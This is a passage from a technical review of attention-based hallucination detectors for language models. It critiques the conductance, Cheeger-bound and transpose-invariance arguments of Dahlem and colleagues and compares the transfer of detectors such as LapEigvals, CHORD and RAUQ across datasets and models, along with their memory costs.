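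Dahlem and colleagues use the fewest bins that meet three conditions. Every bin must contain at least 25 pairs, no bin may be degenerate (for example, contain only one kind of answer), and the absolute rank correlation between score and length must stay below 0.1 in every bin. When they tried other bin counts and correlation limits, the ranking of features stayed broadly similar in most cases.

Dahlem and colleagues called length-controlled AUROC "doubly robust" in an earlier version of their paper. They dropped the name because statisticians use it for estimators that remain valid if either of two underlying models is wrong, and length-controlled AUROC has no such guarantee.

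### When few answers are comparable

The method works best when true and false answers come in similar lengths, which is least true of HaluEval. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 answers of each kind, sorted by length into four bins of 500:

| Bin | Correct | Hallucinated | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 495 | 5 | 2,475 |
| Second | 450 | 50 | 22,500 |
| Third | 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| Longest | 5 | 495 | 2,475 |

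An answer's length bin alone gives an AUROC of 0.97, close to the 0.96 for length on HaluEval. Only 49,950 of the million pairs lie within a bin, so length control discards 95% of the comparisons. The two middle bins supply 90% of the remaining pairs, and each depends on 50 answers of the rarer kind. The result mostly describes unusually long true answers and unusually short false ones, and a detector might do better or worse on typical answers. The minimum of 25 pairs offers little protection, since five answers of each kind meet it.

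The straight line can also remove too little or too much. LLM-Check's score falls along a curve, so a line fitted across a wide bin leaves some of the length effect behind. But if the false answers within a bin are longer and their attention also differs for reasons other than length, the line removes part of that difference as well, and the controlled figure understates the signal.

A benchmark's true and false answers can also differ in ways other than length. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a simple text-similarity baseline that achieved near-perfect detection on widely used benchmarks without access to the model's internals. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words may also introduce bias, since they can both make a model less certain and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. Two seven-token answers can still differ in wording because a person wrote one and ChatGPT wrote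 the other, and length-controlled AUROC does not correct for this difference.

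## Conductance as a measure of bottlenecked and diffuse attention

The main score in the study by Dahlem and colleagues is called conductance. In mathematics, conductance measures how easily something can flow through a network, and it is low when the network has a narrow point. The score is meant to detect two opposite faults. A low value would indicate that attention is trapped in part of the text, while a high value would indicate that it is spread so thinly that the relevant tokens hardly count.

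### A graph with two nodes per token

Dahlem and colleagues represent each token by two nodes, whereas LapEigvals uses one. The query node represents the token as it attends to others, and the key node represents the token as others attend to it. Each link joins a query node i to a key node j and has weight Aᵢⱼ. The links have no direction, so the standard mathematics of undirected graphs applies even though the attention matrix is not symmetric.

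Now divide the nodes into two groups. The cut is the total weight of the links that run from one group to the other. The volume of a group is the total weight of the links at each of its nodes. Each query node contributes 1, because its row sums to 1, and each key node contributes its column total, so a text of n tokens has a total volume of 2n. The conductance of the division is

φ(S) = cut / (the smaller of the two volumes)

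The conductance of a division is the chance of crossing to the other group when starting at a random node in the smaller group (chosen in proportion to its volume) and following a random link (chosen in proportion to its weight). The conductance of the whole head, φ, is the lowest value for any division, so it measures the head's tightest bottleneck.

As an example, the table splits each of the three four-token matrices in half, with both nodes of tokens 1 and 2 on one side and both nodes of tokens 3 and 4 on the other.

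| Matrix | Cut | Volume, tokens 1–2 | Volume, tokens 3–4 | Conductance of this cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 0.50 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 0.14 |
| Uniform | 1.17 | 5.17 | 2.83 | 0.41 |
| First-token | 1.85 | 5.85 | 2.15 | 0.86 |

In the window matrix, the only link between the two sides is the attention weight of 0.5 from token 3 to token 2. The later side has two queries with a volume of 1 each and two keys with column totals of 1 and 0.5, for a total volume of 3.5. The conductance is therefore 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14.

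### Two kinds of concentration at opposite ends

The last rows of the window and first-token matrices diverge from uniform attention by similar amounts, because attention is concentrated in both. Conductance, however, is highest for the first-token matrix, lowest for the window matrix, and in between for the uniform matrix. In the first-token matrix, queries throughout the text link to the first token, which acts as a sink, so dividing the text half-way cuts many strong links. In the window matrix, each token links only to its neighbours, so a division between two neighbours cuts very few links.

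The contrast grows with the length of the text. This table gives the conductance of the half-way cut for three simple heads.

| Head | 4 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on itself, half on the previous token | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Equal attention to all visible tokens | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 on the first token, 0.1 on itself | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A "bottleneck" in this theory is therefore attention trapped locally, not attention to a sink. Dahlem and colleagues obscure this difference by describing the bottleneck fault as over-concentration on a narrow set of positions, which would fit a sink at least as well as a window. But a sink raises conductance, and they interpret high conductance as diffuse attention. A high value could come from a head that spreads its attention evenly or from one that puts nearly all its attention on the start marker. Since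 sinks are common in real models, high conductance alone is poor evidence of diffuse attention.

Conductance also does not depend on what the tokens are. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the right date near the start of a source text has almost the same conductance as one that puts 0.9 on the start marker.

### The Cheeger inequality

Eight nodes can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so for four tokens one can simply try them all. For 100 tokens there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ divisions, and no efficient method is known for finding the lowest conductance in every graph. The Cheeger inequality, a classical result, offers a substitute. It uses the matrix M, which one gets by dividing every entry of the attention matrix by the square root of its column total:

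Mᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / √cⱼ

The singular values of a matrix describe how strongly it transmits different patterns. The squared singular values of M are the eigenvalues of the token-difference operator that Viganò and colleagues use. The largest singular value is therefore always 1, and the second, σ₂, shows how much of a difference between tokens can survive. The inequality says

φ²/2 ≤ 1 − σ₂ ≤ 2φ

In plain terms, σ₂ is close to 1 exactly when the graph has a severe bottleneck. The right half guarantees that a bottleneck pushes σ₂ towards 1, and the left half guarantees that a σ₂ near 1 can only come from a bottleneck. (Dahlem and colleagues attach these two readings to the wrong halves, but this does not affect their use of the result.)

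The four-token matrices are small enough to compare the inequality with the true conductance.

| Matrix | σ₂ | Range for φ given σ₂ | True φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 0.92 | 0.04–0.40 | 0.14 |
| Uniform | 0.61 | 0.20–0.88 | 0.28 |
| First-token | 0.23 | 0.39–1 | 0.78 |

The order is right, but the ranges are wide and overlap. The inequality identifies extreme bottlenecks and says little about heads in the middle.

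Dahlem and colleagues estimate conductance with a spectral sweep. They sort the nodes by their values in the pattern for σ₂, divide the sorted list at each point, and keep the lowest conductance. This requires about 2n divisions instead of exponentially many. In the worst case, the estimate can be wrong by any factor, but on randomised matrices they found it was within a factor of two of the true value.

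The sweep also uses the rescaled matrix M, while conductance is defined on the original attention weights. The two agree when all tokens receive similar amounts of attention and can differ more as the column totals become less equal. In the first-token matrix, the largest column total is 73 times the smallest. The estimate's guarantee is therefore weakest for heads with a strong sink.

A further theorem shows that the rescaling changes σ₂ very little when the column totals are nearly equal. Dahlem and colleagues conclude that the column totals fully account for σ₂ in such cases, but this does not follow. The column totals are all 1 both when every token attends only to itself and when every entry of the matrix is 1/n, yet σ₂ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A causal mask makes equal column totals almost irrelevant, because they can then occur only if every token attends only to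 itself. The last token receives attention only from itself, so its column total can reach 1 only if it attends to nothing else, and the same then applies to each earlier token in turn.

### The 1/5 floor

Dahlem and colleagues also work out how low conductance can go for two idealised heads. They consider only cuts by position, which put both nodes of each of the first t tokens on one side and the remaining nodes on the other.

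For uniform causal attention, let u = 1/(t+1) + 1/(t+2) + … + 1/n. Each token after the cut gives a share of 1/i to each of the t earlier tokens, so the cut is t·u. The volume of the first t tokens turns out to be t·(2 + u). When this is the smaller side,

φ = u / (2 + u)

This can only happen if t is at most half of n. The sum u then has at least n/2 terms, each no smaller than 1/n, so u is at least 1/2 and the conductance is at least 0.5/2.5, or 1/5. A similar argument covers the case where the later side is smaller, so the floor of 1/5 holds for any text of two or more tokens. The actual minimum is higher in long texts, where the lowest conductance of any position cut approaches 0.364, about 32% of the way through.

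The second head attends equally to the w most recent tokens, including the current one. Only the first few tokens after a cut attend across it, so the weight that crosses is at most w regardless of the text's length, while the volume on each side grows with the text. The conductance of a half-way cut is therefore at most 2w/n, which approaches zero as the text gets longer if the window stays fixed. With a window of two tokens and a text of 100, this bound is 0.04 and the exact value is 0.005.

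Conductance is by definition the minimum over all divisions, but the proof of the floor covers only some of them. The abstract omits this restriction. In the four-token uniform matrix, the lowest position cut gives 0.35, while a mixed division, with queries 1 and 2 and key 1 on one side, gives 1.08/3.92, or about 0.28. In long uniform texts, mixed divisions can lower the value to about 0.25. This is still above 1/5, but the theorem does not rule out lower values.

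The floor also does not separate normal heads from faulty ones. Uniform attention is both the benchmark for the floor and the model case of diffuse failure, so a head can stay above 1/5 and still be as diffuse as possible. A head below 1/5 may be working normally, like the previous-token heads that RAUQ relies on.

Dahlem and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the two heads that conductance has no fixed polarity. Low conductance will indicate hallucinations if they come with trapped attention, and high conductance will if they come with diffuse attention. Both heads have the same causal mask, yet only one can have a conductance near zero, and neither formula has a term for whether an answer is correct.

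This is a sound reason not to assume a polarity, but it does not predict one. Dahlem and colleagues describe their theory as falsifiable because benchmarks dominated by bottlenecks and benchmarks dominated by diffuse attention should have opposite polarities. They assign HaluEval to the first group and MedHallu to the second. The theorems do not determine this assignment, which Dahlem and colleagues base on conductance itself. A stricter test would first use another measure, such as the typical distance over which tokens attend, to establish which fault each benchmark contains, and then look at conductance.

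### What transposing a matrix changes

The paper is named after a theorem about the direction of attention. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, so the weight that token i gives to token j becomes the weight that token j gives to token i. A score is the same for M and its transpose, Mᵀ, if it depends only on the singular values of M or only on the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2. Dahlem and colleagues call such scores orientation-blind.

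A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values and the same symmetric part. Transposing M swaps the "query" and "key" labels in its graph but leaves every link in place.

The paper illustrates the point with two tokens and a single link between them:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2 attends to token 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Token 1 attends to token 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Information flows in opposite directions in the two cases, but both matrices have singular values 1 and 0. The example is schematic, because each matrix has a row of zeros and softmax always produces rows that sum to 1.

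The second matrix could not occur in a model that writes from left to right, because the causal mask prevents token 1 from attending to token 2. A detector therefore never has to choose between a causal head and its transpose. Taking the symmetric part of M also loses no information in this case. Every entry of M above the diagonal is zero, so one can recover M from the symmetric part by doubling the entries below the diagonal, keeping the diagonal and setting the rest to zero. Information is lost only when a method reduces the matrix to its eigenvalues or singular values, and the loss mostly concerns which tokens attend to which, not whether attention points forwards or backwards.

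The theorem matters more in practice for models without a causal mask, such as BERT. In BERT, each token could attend to the next token in one head and to the previous token in another, wrapping around at the ends of the sequence. The two attention matrices are transposes of each other, so any score based on singular values is the same for both.

### The asymmetry coefficient

To measure what such scores leave out, Dahlem and colleagues introduce the asymmetry coefficient

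G = ‖(M − Mᵀ)/2‖ / ‖M‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. G is 0 if M equals its transpose. They also prove that G limits every other score. If a score changes by at most L for each unit of change in M, then its values for M and Mᵀ differ by at most 2L·‖(M − Mᵀ)/2‖. When this antisymmetric part is small, no such score can be very sensitive to direction.

G measures the size of the asymmetry but not its direction. It has the same value for M and Mᵀ, and in the two-token example it is 0.71 in both directions. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge this, although their abstract presents G as the measure of direction. As the next step, they suggest a signed score that would compare M − Mᵀ with a template for one direction.

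With a causal mask, G has a simpler meaning. Each entry below the diagonal of M faces a zero above it, and the formula reduces to

G = √(p/2)

where p is the share of the sum of squared entries that lies off the diagonal. G therefore compares the attention tokens give to others with the attention they give to themselves, after the rescaling by column totals. This makes it closer to LLM-Check's attention score, which uses only self-attention, than to a measure of direction. Its largest possible value is 0.71.

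For the four-token examples, G is 0.56 for the first-token matrix and 0.38 for both the uniform and window matrices. The uniform and window matrices have very different conductances, so the two measures provide different information.

If G is 0 in a causal head, every token attends only to itself, which Dahlem and colleagues call temporal isolation. Under their definition, the graph then splits into separate pairs, each with one query and one key. A cut between the pairs has zero weight, so conductance is 0 and σ₂ is 1. Both symmetric measures therefore detect total isolation without G, although a diagram in the June 2026 version presents it as a fault that only G can detect while conductance looks normal.

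G can also depend on text length. Dahlem and colleagues prove that if every token after the first gives the first token at least a share c of its attention, G is at least c/2 at any length. But the proof applies to the attention matrix, and they define G on the rescaled matrix M, where the guarantee fails. For the head in which each later token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to itself, G computed on the attention matrix rises from 0.59 with 4 tokens to 0.70 with 100. Computed on M, it falls from 0.52 to 0.20, because dividing by small column totals inflates the later tokens' self-attention. G may therefore differ between long and short answers for reasons unrelated to how the model uses its context.

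### Detectors that the theorem covers

Dahlem and colleagues conclude that the theorem limits what several existing detectors can measure. This is correct for LLM-Check's attention score, because transposing a matrix leaves its diagonal unchanged. It is also correct for two other measures they list, conductance and σ₂.

They say the theorem applies to LapEigvals because the method uses the Laplacian of a "symmetrized graph", in which links have no direction, and they refer to a supplement for the derivation. They did not run LapEigvals as a baseline, partly because, they argued, the theorem applies to it whatever its empirical performance. But in the 2025 paper that introduced the method, Binkowski and colleagues define a directed graph, count only the attention a token receives, and never average the two directions.

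Dahlem and colleagues also list the lookback ratio as transpose-invariant, and in the same passage they object that it reduces each attention matrix to a single number. But the ratio can still depend on direction, because Chuang and colleagues compute it from one row of the matrix, and transposing replaces that row with a column.

The four-token matrices can be used to check both claims. The table shows the results of each method's own formula before and after transposing the attention matrix. As before, tokens 1 and 2 are the source text, and the ratio comes from the last row.

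| Measure | Uniform | Uniform, transposed | First-token | First-token, transposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check's attention score | −0.79 | −0.79 | −2.07 | −2.07 |
| LapEigvals, tokens 1 to 4 | −0.48, −0.14, −0.04, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.09, −0.03, 0, 0 | 0, 0.40, 0.28, 0.20 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

LLM-Check's score stays the same, as the theorem implies, while the other two change. Each column of the transposed uniform matrix is a former row of equal shares, so the average attention each token receives equals its attention to itself, and the difference is zero. The lookback ratio falls to zero because the only nonzero entry in the last row of the transposed matrix is the last token's attention to itself.

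LapEigvals and the lookback ratio, as originally defined, are therefore not orientation-blind. SinkProbe, a later detector by Binkowski and colleagues, is not orientation-blind either, because its sink scores are averages over the columns of the attention matrix, and transposing the matrix turns those columns into rows.

The mistake affects one of the paper's predictions. Dahlem and colleagues expect the lookback ratio to fail where G is most informative, in the small model Pythia-160M on HaluEval. The ratio may well fail there, since HaluEval's very short answers provide little data for comparing attention to the source with attention to the answer, but that failure would not confirm the theorem.

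LLM-Check's hidden score and EigenTrack are both based on a model's internal vectors. EigenTrack is a trained classifier that follows the spectrum of these vectors through a text. Both methods use a covariance matrix, which records how measurements vary together. This matrix always equals its own transpose, so the theorem adds no constraint. The paper's scope table therefore places both outside the theorem, although other passages name EigenTrack among the affected methods. The theorem also doesn't cover TOHA, because the length of its spanning tree is not a function of singular values or eigenvalues.

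The theorem does apply to two methods that the paper does not list. The token-difference spectrum of Viganò and colleagues depends only on the singular values of M, and Khazem's Free-Energy Signatures include the symmetrising step that Dahlem and colleagues wrongly attribute to LapEigvals. Being covered by the theorem is not a serious weakness for decoder models, because the causal mask already fixes the direction.

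## Performance on new data, new models and against other detectors

Most trained attention probes were tested on answers from the same model and data set as their training answers. But someone using such a probe may have no labelled answers to their own kind of question, or may run a different model.

### Training on one data set and testing on another

In 2025, Binkowski and colleagues trained one LapEigvals probe on each of six data sets and tested every probe on all six. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers at a temperature of 1. Each row of the table gives the AUROC of one probe.

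| Trained on | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD v2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| NQ-Open | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

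HaluEval, NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly consist of short factual questions, and probes transfer well between them. A probe trained on one of these four datasets and tested on another scores on average 0.04 lower than a probe trained on the test dataset's own questions. The largest drop is on HaluEval, from 0.873 with its own probe to 0.792 with the NQ-Open probe.

Probes trained on the same four sets transfer less well to CoQA's conversations, with drops of 0.13 to 0.17. A probe trained on CoQA loses only 0.05 to 0.10 on those sets. CoQA's longer inputs may lead a probe to learn features that generalize better, but the study did not test this. Lookback Lens also lost accuracy when transferred between tasks if it scored sliding windows.

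On TruthfulQA, probes trained on other data sets lose between 0.20 and 0.31. The one trained on TriviaQA scores 0.52, no better than the 0.54 that the untrained self-attention score reached in the same study. The Laplacian doesn't help here either, since a probe on the plain attention eigenvalues transferred to TruthfulQA better than LapEigvals did from four of the five other data sets.

TruthfulQA's small size could explain why a probe trained on it does badly elsewhere, but not why probes trained on thousands of other answers do badly on it. The kind of error may matter more. Models often get trivia questions wrong because they lack the fact, but when they repeat a popular myth they are recalling something they learned well. A probe trained on trivia may therefore detect failed recall rather than falsehood, and so miss myths. RAUQ had a similar problem, since many of the TruthfulQA answers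 it rated most certain were misconceptions.

The probe trained on TruthfulQA itself reaches 0.83, so attention must differ between true and false answers there too. This only partly answers the objection, because the difference could come from answer length or question difficulty.

### Moving a probe to another model

A LapEigvals probe has separate weights for each attention head, so it does not work on a model with a different number of heads, as Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge. Even when two models have the same number, heads in matching positions may have different functions.

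*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors work on models they have never seen. Eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered questions from seven benchmarks. The benchmarks included five data sets from the LapEigvals study or its successor, plus programming tasks and requests that require calling a software tool. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an admission of ignorance as truthful. Detectors that required training were trained on two of the model families and tested on the third.

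To give every model the same number of attention features, Deng and colleagues changed LapEigvals as follows:

1. They chose the same number of layers in every model, at matching relative depths, and the same window of answer tokens.
2. For each head in those layers, they kept only the attention among the chosen tokens and made this small matrix symmetric.
3. They built a normalised Laplacian from it and took the smallest eigenvalues, leaving out the trivial one.
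4. They replaced the values of the separate heads with their mean and standard deviation in each layer.

The adapted version keeps little of the original method beyond the use of Laplacian eigenvalues. It drops all attention to the prompt, including attention to the start marker. CHORD's own detector uses three layers and three tokens. If the LapEigvals baseline used the same window, each head had two nontrivial eigenvalues and the classifier received 12 numbers per answer, while the original method starts from up to 102,400.

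The table gives AUROC averaged over the seven benchmarks for four of the target models. SAPLMA is a probe on internal vectors. InterrogateLLM, which needs no training, prompts the model to reconstruct the question from the answer and treats a poor match as a sign of hallucination.

| Target model | Adapted LapEigvals | SAPLMA | Semantic entropy | InterrogateLLM | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
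| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The adapted LapEigvals is no better than guessing on any of these models, and SAPLMA is hardly better. SAPLMA is at a clear disadvantage because the same entry of an internal vector, say the 500th, has no common meaning across models. The attention features must fail for another reason, since they are averages over heads, which are comparable between models. The reduction to averages may have removed most of the information, or a higher value of a feature may indicate a hallucination in one model family and a correct answer in another.

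Another experiment favours the second explanation. Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The ordinary trained baselines averaged 0.64 to 0.68. If LapEigvals used the same reduced features in this experiment, those features still contained some information about errors and lost it only when the model changed. InterrogateLLM, which requires no labels, scored higher than all of these baselines, at 0.72.

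Most studies of attention detectors used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-35B extend the range. But these results come from a heavily reduced version of LapEigvals, tested on models whose answers it was not trained on. They do not show how well the original LapEigvals would work on a 70-billion-parameter model if trained on that model's own answers.

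CHORD uses internal vectors, not attention matrices, although LapEigvals inspired its use of relations between tokens. It pads every model's vectors to 8,192 entries and cuts them into 64 blocks. Taking these blocks from three layers at three late answer tokens gives 576 nodes, and a small network learns from the differences between every pair of nodes. Training repeatedly holds out one of the source models and favours updates that also help on that model. CHORD was the best method in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average score of 0.80. Its average fell to 0.71 without the pairwise comparisons and to 0.73 without holding out models.

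Deng and colleagues attribute transfer between models to the relations between tokens, but one of their preliminary experiments is hard to explain this way. A plain average of the internal vectors transferred at close to chance, while an average weighted by those relations reached 0.62 to 0.67. Both averages are in each model's own coordinates, so it is unclear why different weights would make one transfer so much better.

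### Missing knowledge and conflicting source texts

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, compared detectors on two kinds of error. They call an error extrinsic if the model lacks or fails to retrieve knowledge from its training, and intrinsic if the answer contradicts the prompt or adds to it. (This use of "extrinsic" differs from the common one.)

For missing knowledge, they used questions based on Wikipedia and requests for information about invented things. For conflicts with the prompt, they used SQuAD questions that the passage does not answer, passages that contradict well-known facts, and passages that contradict themselves. Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters wrote the answers. They labelled most of the answers with an automatic measure of consistency with the reference, and people labelled the answers about invented things.

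Semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers, was the best detector of missing knowledge but did badly on conflicts with the prompt. Suppose a museum's leaflet gives the opening year as 1987 in one paragraph and 1978 in another. The model should report the contradiction, but if it picks 1987 every time, the sampled answers agree and semantic entropy is low. A model that has to guess the year without a leaflet is more likely to give different answers.

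Hajji and colleagues also tested new versions of RAUQ, which combines token probabilities with attention to the previous token. One version uses the average attention to all the input tokens instead, on the assumption that a model with little attention on its input is relying on something else. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the passages that contradict themselves:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
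| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| RAUQ, previous token | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, average over input tokens | 0.722 |
| RAUQ, average over all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

Hajji and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that attention reveals conflicts with the input. The formula suggests a different explanation. The attention shares in a row sum to 1, so the average over 300 input tokens is at most 1/300. The attention term in RAUQ's recurrence then almost vanishes, and the confidence in every token after the first is close to α·pᵢ, the token's probability multiplied by a constant. If the first token's confidence is simply p₁, as in the original RAUQ, the uncertainty of an answer with T tokens is approximately

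average of −ln pᵢ + (1 − 1/T)·(−ln α)

The first term is the logarithm of perplexity, and the second depends only on the number of tokens. With α = 0.2 and a probability of 0.9 for every token, a two-token answer has an uncertainty of 0.91 and a ten-token answer has 1.55. The version that averages over the input is therefore nearly perplexity plus a penalty for length. Perplexity alone scored 0.504, so the penalty could account for most of the gain if models use fewer words to report a contradiction than to give an answer.

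The equal results for the last two versions fit this explanation. Hajji and colleagues attribute the match to generally low attention values. They chose α, which sets the strength of the length penalty, to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they then reported, and they did not include answer length as a baseline. The approximation does not apply to the original RAUQ, which uses larger attention values, but RAUQ also favours short answers.

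When Hajji and colleagues pooled all their data sets, the original RAUQ had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 across the six models, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for semantic entropy and 0.68 to 0.78 for perplexity. On pooled data, a score gets a higher AUROC if it tracks which data set a question comes from. Mistral-7B's scores, for example, were low for answerable SQuAD questions, higher for unanswerable ones and highest for questions about invented things. Hajji and colleagues found the signal harder to distinguish among the unanswerable questions alone.

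### Hidden-state and sampling detectors on the same answers

Viganò and colleagues computed attention, probability and sampling scores for the same answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives prediction rejection ratios, for which 1 is ideal. The agreement graph is the best sampling method. It links ten sampled answers according to whether a separate model classifies one as implying another, and computes its score from the graph's Laplacian eigenvalues.

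| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Mean, four question sets | Mean, two summary sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement graph (sampling) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Semantic entropy (sampling) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| RAUQ | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Token-difference score | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Token-difference score, answer tokens only | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
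| LLM-Check's attention score | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.69 |

The agreement graph does very well on TriviaQA and badly on TruthfulQA. Sampled answers vary when the model does not know a fact, but agree when it repeats a misconception. The difference in performance supports the distinction Hajji and colleagues draw, although neither data set has a source text that an answer could contradict. Mean token entropy, which needs neither extra samples nor attention matrices, performs best on TruthfulQA.

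Attention has its clearest advantage on summaries, where the token-difference score also beats perplexity, at 0.46, but this advantage over probability scores disappeared with Qwen2.5-7B. The version that uses only answer tokens nearly matches the best sampling method on questions but falls behind on summaries, so a user would need to know which version suits the task. LLM-Check's attention score had a strongly negative result, which means it tended to reject the better summaries first.

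In *MMD-Flagger*, Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025) compared attention features with internal vectors as inputs to a detector that needs no labels. The model writes five extra answers at each of ten temperatures. At each temperature, the detector measures how far the features of these answers are from those of the original answer. They expect this distance to grow steadily as temperature rises if the original answer is faithful, and to fall and then rise if it is hallucinated.

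They tested the method on a multilingual benchmark of factual claims, using four settings for the LapEigvals features and four for the internal vectors. The table shows the range of AUROC for each.

| Model | LapEigvals features | Internal vectors | EigenScore, better of two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50–0.62 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.47–0.62 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.51 |
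| Gemma-3-4B | 0.47–0.74 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.58 |

With the best setting, the attention features beat the internal vectors on all three models, but finding that setting requires labels. On Gemma-3-4B, the attention features scored 0.74 with the ten largest eigenvalues of each head, 0.56 with the 100 largest, and 0.47 with the ten largest and a different distance measure. On Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary word embeddings from the model's first layer scored 0.64, higher than both the attention features and the internal vectors.

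With trained probes, too, neither attention nor internal vectors gave consistently better results across the experiments with Lookback Lens and those by Gupta and Buscaldi.

### Access and memory

Commercial services typically return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention matrices, so their users would have to run the answers through an open model with forced scoring to get the matrices.

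Even with an open model, memory is an obstacle. For a prompt and answer of 8,000 tokens in total, one attention matrix has 64 million entries and takes up 128 megabytes at two bytes per entry. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of these matrices, which would take up 131 gigabytes, about eight times as much as the model's weights. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120, which would take up 655 gigabytes. Leaving out the zeros above the diagonal would halve these totals.

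Binkowski and colleagues extracted the attention matrices on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. With Llama-3.1-8B loaded, the card can hold all the matrices for a text of about 3,400 tokens. That was enough for short questions with brief answers, but it would not be enough for long documents. Processing one layer at a time and deleting its matrices before the next reduces the memory needed to hold the matrices for 8,000 tokens to about 4 gigabytes.

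Fast attention software such as FlashAttention saves memory by computing each matrix in small blocks and never storing the whole. Switching it off to obtain the matrices makes the model slower. Some detectors could avoid this, because the softmax formula allows several statistics to be computed without the full matrix:

- A token's attention to itself, which LLM-Check uses, requires one dot product and the sum of exponentials for that row. For all tokens and heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the results fill only 16 megabytes.
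- The attention to the prompt, which the lookback ratio uses, is the output of a head whose value vectors are replaced by 1 for prompt tokens and 0 for answer tokens.
- The entropy of a row, which van Dijk uses, follows from running the head with its key vectors in place of its value vectors. The entropy is the logarithm of the row's sum of exponentials minus the dot product of the query and this output, divided by the square root of d.

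The column averages that LapEigvals and SinkProbe use are less convenient, because each one depends on all later rows. The software would have to go through the blocks a second time, but it could add up the columns without storing the matrix.

The token-difference score takes more computation. It avoids computing eigenvalues one by one but still needs the product of the attention matrix and its transpose at every step of the answer. For one head and 8,000 tokens, each product takes about 85 billion multiplications, even after skipping the zeros and using the symmetry of the result. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B does about 8 billion multiplications with its weights to generate a token. Updating the previous step's product would take much less computation, but it requires storing a matrix of 64 million entries for every head in use.
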